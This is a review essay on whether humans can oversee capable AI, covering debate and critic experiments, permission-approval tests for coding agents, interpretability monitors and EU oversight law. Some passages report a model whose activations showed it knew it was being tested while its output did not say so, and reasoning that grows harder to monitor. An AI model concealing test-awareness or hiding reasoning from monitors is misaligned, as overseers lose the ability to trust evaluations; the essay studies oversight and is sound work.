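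The benefit of debate returned when the models were better prepared. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had models write many candidate arguments and picked the most persuasive. Human judges answering questions about a story they couldn't read were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made it less accurate.

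The comparison with a single adviser in these experiments is harsh because the researchers assign that adviser the wrong answer half of the time, while real models are usually right more often. A judge who always believes the adviser does no better than chance. The adviser does show that one-sided persuasion can mislead people, however. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. In 140 sessions, an adviser argued for the wrong answer to a person who had started with the right one, and the person gave up the right answer in about half of them.

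Overall, Rahman and colleagues' participants were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the ten-point difference between the final figures came from the gain with debate, and the rest came from the lower starting accuracy and small loss with the adviser.

In all of these experiments, the debaters had documents to draw on. Debate may help less without them, because the debaters can't quote a passage that settles the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test without hidden documents. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of claims about little-known science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged one debate.

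| Experiment | What the debaters could consult | Right after a debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | A story the judge had not read | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | A story the judge had not read | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference documents | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Nothing extra | 58% | 49% |

Only 41.3% of Carro and colleagues' participants chose the right claim before the debate, and 57.6% did afterwards, a significant improvement. But the first score was unusually low for a choice between two answers, and the scores of people who are guessing tend to move back towards 50% on a second try, which may account for part of the rise. Two other groups answered the same question before and after reading a debate. The published percentages imply that the three groups had 324 members in total, of whom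 about 48% were right beforehand and 59% afterwards. A gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than sixteen.

People were still wrong about four times in ten. Carro and colleagues put the same questions to several commercial models weaker than the debaters. Before reading any debate, these models were right 85% to 93% of the time, so a participant would have done much better by asking one of them. Debate is meant for questions on which nobody can trust a model's direct answer, so people may have to accept lower accuracy there. But these results don't show that people could use debate to supervise a much stronger system.

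### Opposing arguments when the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use. They told 192 people that a model was right most of the time, and gave each four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

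Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly more often than the others, who were right 69% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, people who read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answers in general, and their stated confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

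Adding the opposing argument made people agree with the model less, whereas the one-sided explanations in the used-car experiment made them agree more. Neither experiment clearly shows that people became better at telling which answers to accept.

Luck also explains some of the errors that people appeared to catch in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer to a question the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, the person drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information from several replies, which is closer to what supervisors would need to do.

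### Critics that point to a fault

A critic has a narrower job than a debater. It points out faults in an answer so that a person can check them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. They compared it with paid reviewers who typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

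The researchers paid people to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, so the mistakes were known in advance. The critic caught substantially more of these bugs than the reviewers did. One of its warnings was about a program that was meant to keep users inside a safe folder but checked only how the folder's name began. A user could get around the check with a similarly named folder, and a programmer can test this in a few minutes.

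The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. When reviewers started from the critic's comments, their reviews were more complete than those they wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's. The experiment measured the quality of reviews but not whether anyone went on to accept faulty code.

Reviewers often deleted comments they thought were wrong. They added their own less often, so a bug the critic missed was likely to remain uncaught.

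## What follows for human oversight of frontier AI systems?

Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, now often work as agents. An agent can run code, edit files and send messages on its own, so the person in charge supervises a stream of actions instead of reading one answer. Policymakers and companies have largely settled on human oversight as a safeguard, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe. The research on risk scores gives a reason to doubt that a human reviewer with an explanation is enough:

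1. A reviewer makes a system safer only if she can tell its good outputs from its bad ones.
2. Seeing how a model works does not reliably give her that ability.
3. A reviewer who is free to decide also follows her own aims and incentives.
4. So a human reviewer plus an explanation is not in itself evidence of safe oversight.

A particular reviewer may oversee a frontier system well, but someone has to check whether they do. Most of the evidence for this conclusion comes from judges and lay people using simple scores, so each step of the argument needs testing on frontier systems.

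The claim about telling good from bad is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a reviewer who can't tell them apart blocks 30% of everything. On average she stops 3 dangerous actions and 297 harmless ones. Of the 700 she approves, 7 are dangerous, which is still 1%. If b is the share of actions that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous actions she blocks and f the share of harmless actions she blocks, then

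dangerous share of approved actions = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

When s equals f, this equals b, so she has reduced the amount of work the agent does without making the approved part any safer. She could still be useful if the damage is visible and reversible, since someone who can't read a program can see that a website has gone down and stop the agent.

### Do people notice a dangerous command?

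Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked the user's permission before each action by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well that worked. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid professional testers each saw one permission request with a clearly dangerous command swapped in. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

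Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. A second check matters most for the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but the testers caught only 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been spread evenly across all commands. The combined rate assumes that people behave the same way when they know an automated check has already passed a command, which the experiment didn't test.

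The testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random, so the testers who saw a dangerous command late may have differed from those who saw one early.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The formula above requires auto mode's false alarm rate, which Anthropic does not report for this test. The testers were working on a practice project with nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code, though they knew that someone was evaluating them.

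The result concerns quick approvals of single commands. Users seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. In ordinary use, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Perhaps this is because users can compare a plan with what they want, while a single command may mean little to them.

### Is a frontier system easier to check than a risk score?

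Work by a frontier AI system is in some ways easier to check than a risk score. A judge has to wait months or years to learn whether a forecast of rearrest was right, but a programmer can run a program right away, and proof-checking software can verify every step of a formal proof. The reviewer then has to make sure that the tests, or the formal statement of the theorem, match what she wanted, which still takes skill but is a smaller job than checking every line.

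An AI company can also train specialist reviewers and give them good tools and hours to work, while Dane County's commissioner had three to seven minutes per hearing. The company can plant mistakes to see whether reviewers find them. The selective labels problem is also less severe, because the company can often run a blocked command on a copy of the system to see what would have happened, while a court can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

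Other differences make oversight harder. A weakness in a program may do no damage for years, and nobody can rerun a company's history to see whether an agent's strategic advice was bad. The system may also know more than its overseer, and people paired with a model stronger than they are have usually done worse than the model alone. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of automation can erode the critical thinking that reviewers need.

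The volume of AI output also makes oversight harder. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly supervise through summaries and alerts. Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic does, but others may face the same problem later.

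### What if neither answer is wrong?

Much expert work consists of choices with more than one defensible answer. In a randomised trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

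On the analytical decisions they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A person who ignored the agent would match a coin flip half the time. So if the agent's preference settled a share d of the decisions, and the rest matched by chance,

d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86

which gives d = 0.72. On this reading, the coin flips settled nearly three quarters of the analytical decisions. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

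None of this counts as overreliance, because neither option was wrong. An analyst who thinks two methods are equally good loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. But a company that employs an expert as an independent check gets less independence than it thinks, and asking the expert won't reveal this. More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

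With 50 participants, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. An agent that presents both options evenly would probably have less influence than one that argues for a side.

### What can anyone see inside a frontier model?

Nobody has a complete, readable account of how a frontier model works, and two of the teams that set out to produce one have changed their priorities. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break a model into understandable parts and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had already announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

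Existing tools can still reveal things the model didn't write. One of them translates a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works, into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Leaving something important out of a description makes the rebuilding harder, so the descriptions should become more informative during training, as they did in tests on three Claude models.

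During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this tool found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although its output didn't mention this. An auditor who read only the output would have missed it. But the tool's training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description could contain a false detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction of the activations, and that detail would read as smoothly as the rest. The researchers therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods.

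Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, the team doesn't yet consider such methods reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but thinks they can catch problems that other monitoring misses. That makes sense as long as nobody has a complete account of the model, because an alarm gives investigators something to follow up, while the absence of one may only mean that the monitor didn't cover the relevant part of the model.

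Meanwhile, the easier method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out, is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

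Better tools would only partly solve the problem. Readable models helped researchers find the apartment formula's flaw and the asthma rule, but seeing the formula didn't help participants in the apartment experiments catch its mistakes. In a test where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool also outperformed the alternatives. The evidence is therefore decent for giving investigators a view inside a model, but much weaker for showing the same view to everyone who has to approve the model's outputs.

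### What do users do when they are free to choose?

Judges worried about blame and about what young offenders deserved. A developer supervising a coding agent has the simpler aim of finishing her work, and every permission request interrupts her.

Suppose a user needs 20 seconds to read a command properly, and one command in 10,000 would destroy a day's work. Checking all 10,000 would take her about 56 hours and save her eight hours of work, so from her point of view it is reasonable to approve commands without checking them. If the bad command would instead leak her customers' data, checking might well be worth 56 hours, but much of the benefit would go to other people.

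Users' behaviour fits this account. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. But no study has separated incentives from inattention, so this step in the argument has the least direct evidence on frontier systems. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove neglect either, because users who reviewed every request correctly would also approve 97% if the other 3% were unsafe.

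Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

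Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, and watching may be a better use of their attention. But the figures only cover how often users intervened, not whether they did so at the right moment or how many mistakes they missed. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

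The same study covered the service through which other companies build on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. These figures are approximate because Claude made the classifications and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

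Some companies let AI agents make certain changes to live systems after automated checks alone, without human review, or plan to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of organisations using autonomous agents were in one of these two groups in an August 2026 survey. The figure was 75% a month earlier, but such a large drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

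### What does European law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

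Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, published in July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new start dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Omnibus also softened a general duty on training. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must support that understanding.

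Whether Article 14 applies depends on how an organisation uses a system, so a model isn't high-risk just because it is powerful. A frontier model would normally fall under the rule when it ranks job applicants, but normally not when it writes software for an online shop.

Article 14 recognises that people may follow a system too readily, but awareness of automation bias is probably a weak protection. The warning that seemed to help in the apartment experiments told people to look at the odd layout, while a general reminder about bias doesn't tell a reviewer what to check. The article also sets no standard that would show whether oversight works, such as a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

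Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, objected to this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. He argued that the policies can also do harm, because a promise of human review gives false reassurance about a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

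Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

This could delay useful tools, and people usually decide better with a model than without one. Green was also writing about governments. Companies replace frontier models so quickly that a test of reviewers with one model may be out of date by the time it is finished. These are reasons to keep the tests short and concentrate them on uses where a mistake would be serious, but not to count an untested reviewer as a safeguard.

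### Which oversight practices have evidence behind them?

Moderate evidence supports asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the system's, though nearly all of it comes from short laboratory tasks. This approach did best in Green and Chen's comparison, although similar designs in the meal experiment cut overreliance without raising overall accuracy. However, in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial with analysts, participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch because of an agent that favoured the other option.

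A reviewer's first judgement is still worth recording, because comparing it with her final judgement shows what the agent changed. She can't write a large program just to compare it with the agent's version, but before seeing that version she can write down what the program must do and what would make her reject it.

The evidence that outcome feedback helps is suggestive at best. The favourable results come from comparing different studies, and Green and Chen's randomised test found no benefit. Feedback may work better with frontier systems than in courts, because a failed test or a planted error can show reviewers within minutes whether they were right, but this still needs to be tested experimentally.

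Strong evidence supports using planted errors to measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. Without them, Anthropic would have known that users approve 97% of requests but not that testers miss most dangerous commands. The number of planted errors matters, because when a reviewer catches all n of them, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the true miss rate is roughly 3/n. A reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 could still be missing 10% of errors. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. The command in Anthropic's test was clearly dangerous, so catch rates for subtle errors may be lower still. The test doesn't show whether planting errors also makes reviewers more alert.

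Records of overrides are necessary for studying oversight, but there is little evidence that keeping them improves decisions. Researchers could estimate how well bail judges did only because the court had recorded the recommendations, the decisions and what happened next. A useful record for an AI agent would include the reviewer's first judgement, the agent's proposal, the reviewer's final decision and the outcome. The software should create this record rather than relying on the reviewer's memory, because few of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Even a good log can miss workarounds, such as when the pretrial officers influenced a score's inputs instead of overriding the score.

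The evidence most strongly supports testing the person and the system together, because results for each alone are a poor guide to how the pair will do. For example, the table shows that a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment adds almost nothing to auto mode. A proper test would randomly assign cases to the system alone, the reviewer alone or both, with the reviewers, time limits and workload that the organisation will really have. It would count false alarms as well as missed errors, and give some reviewers the explanation and others only the output. It would need repeating for each major new model, because reviewers who have learned one model's weaknesses may not recognise the next model's mistakes.
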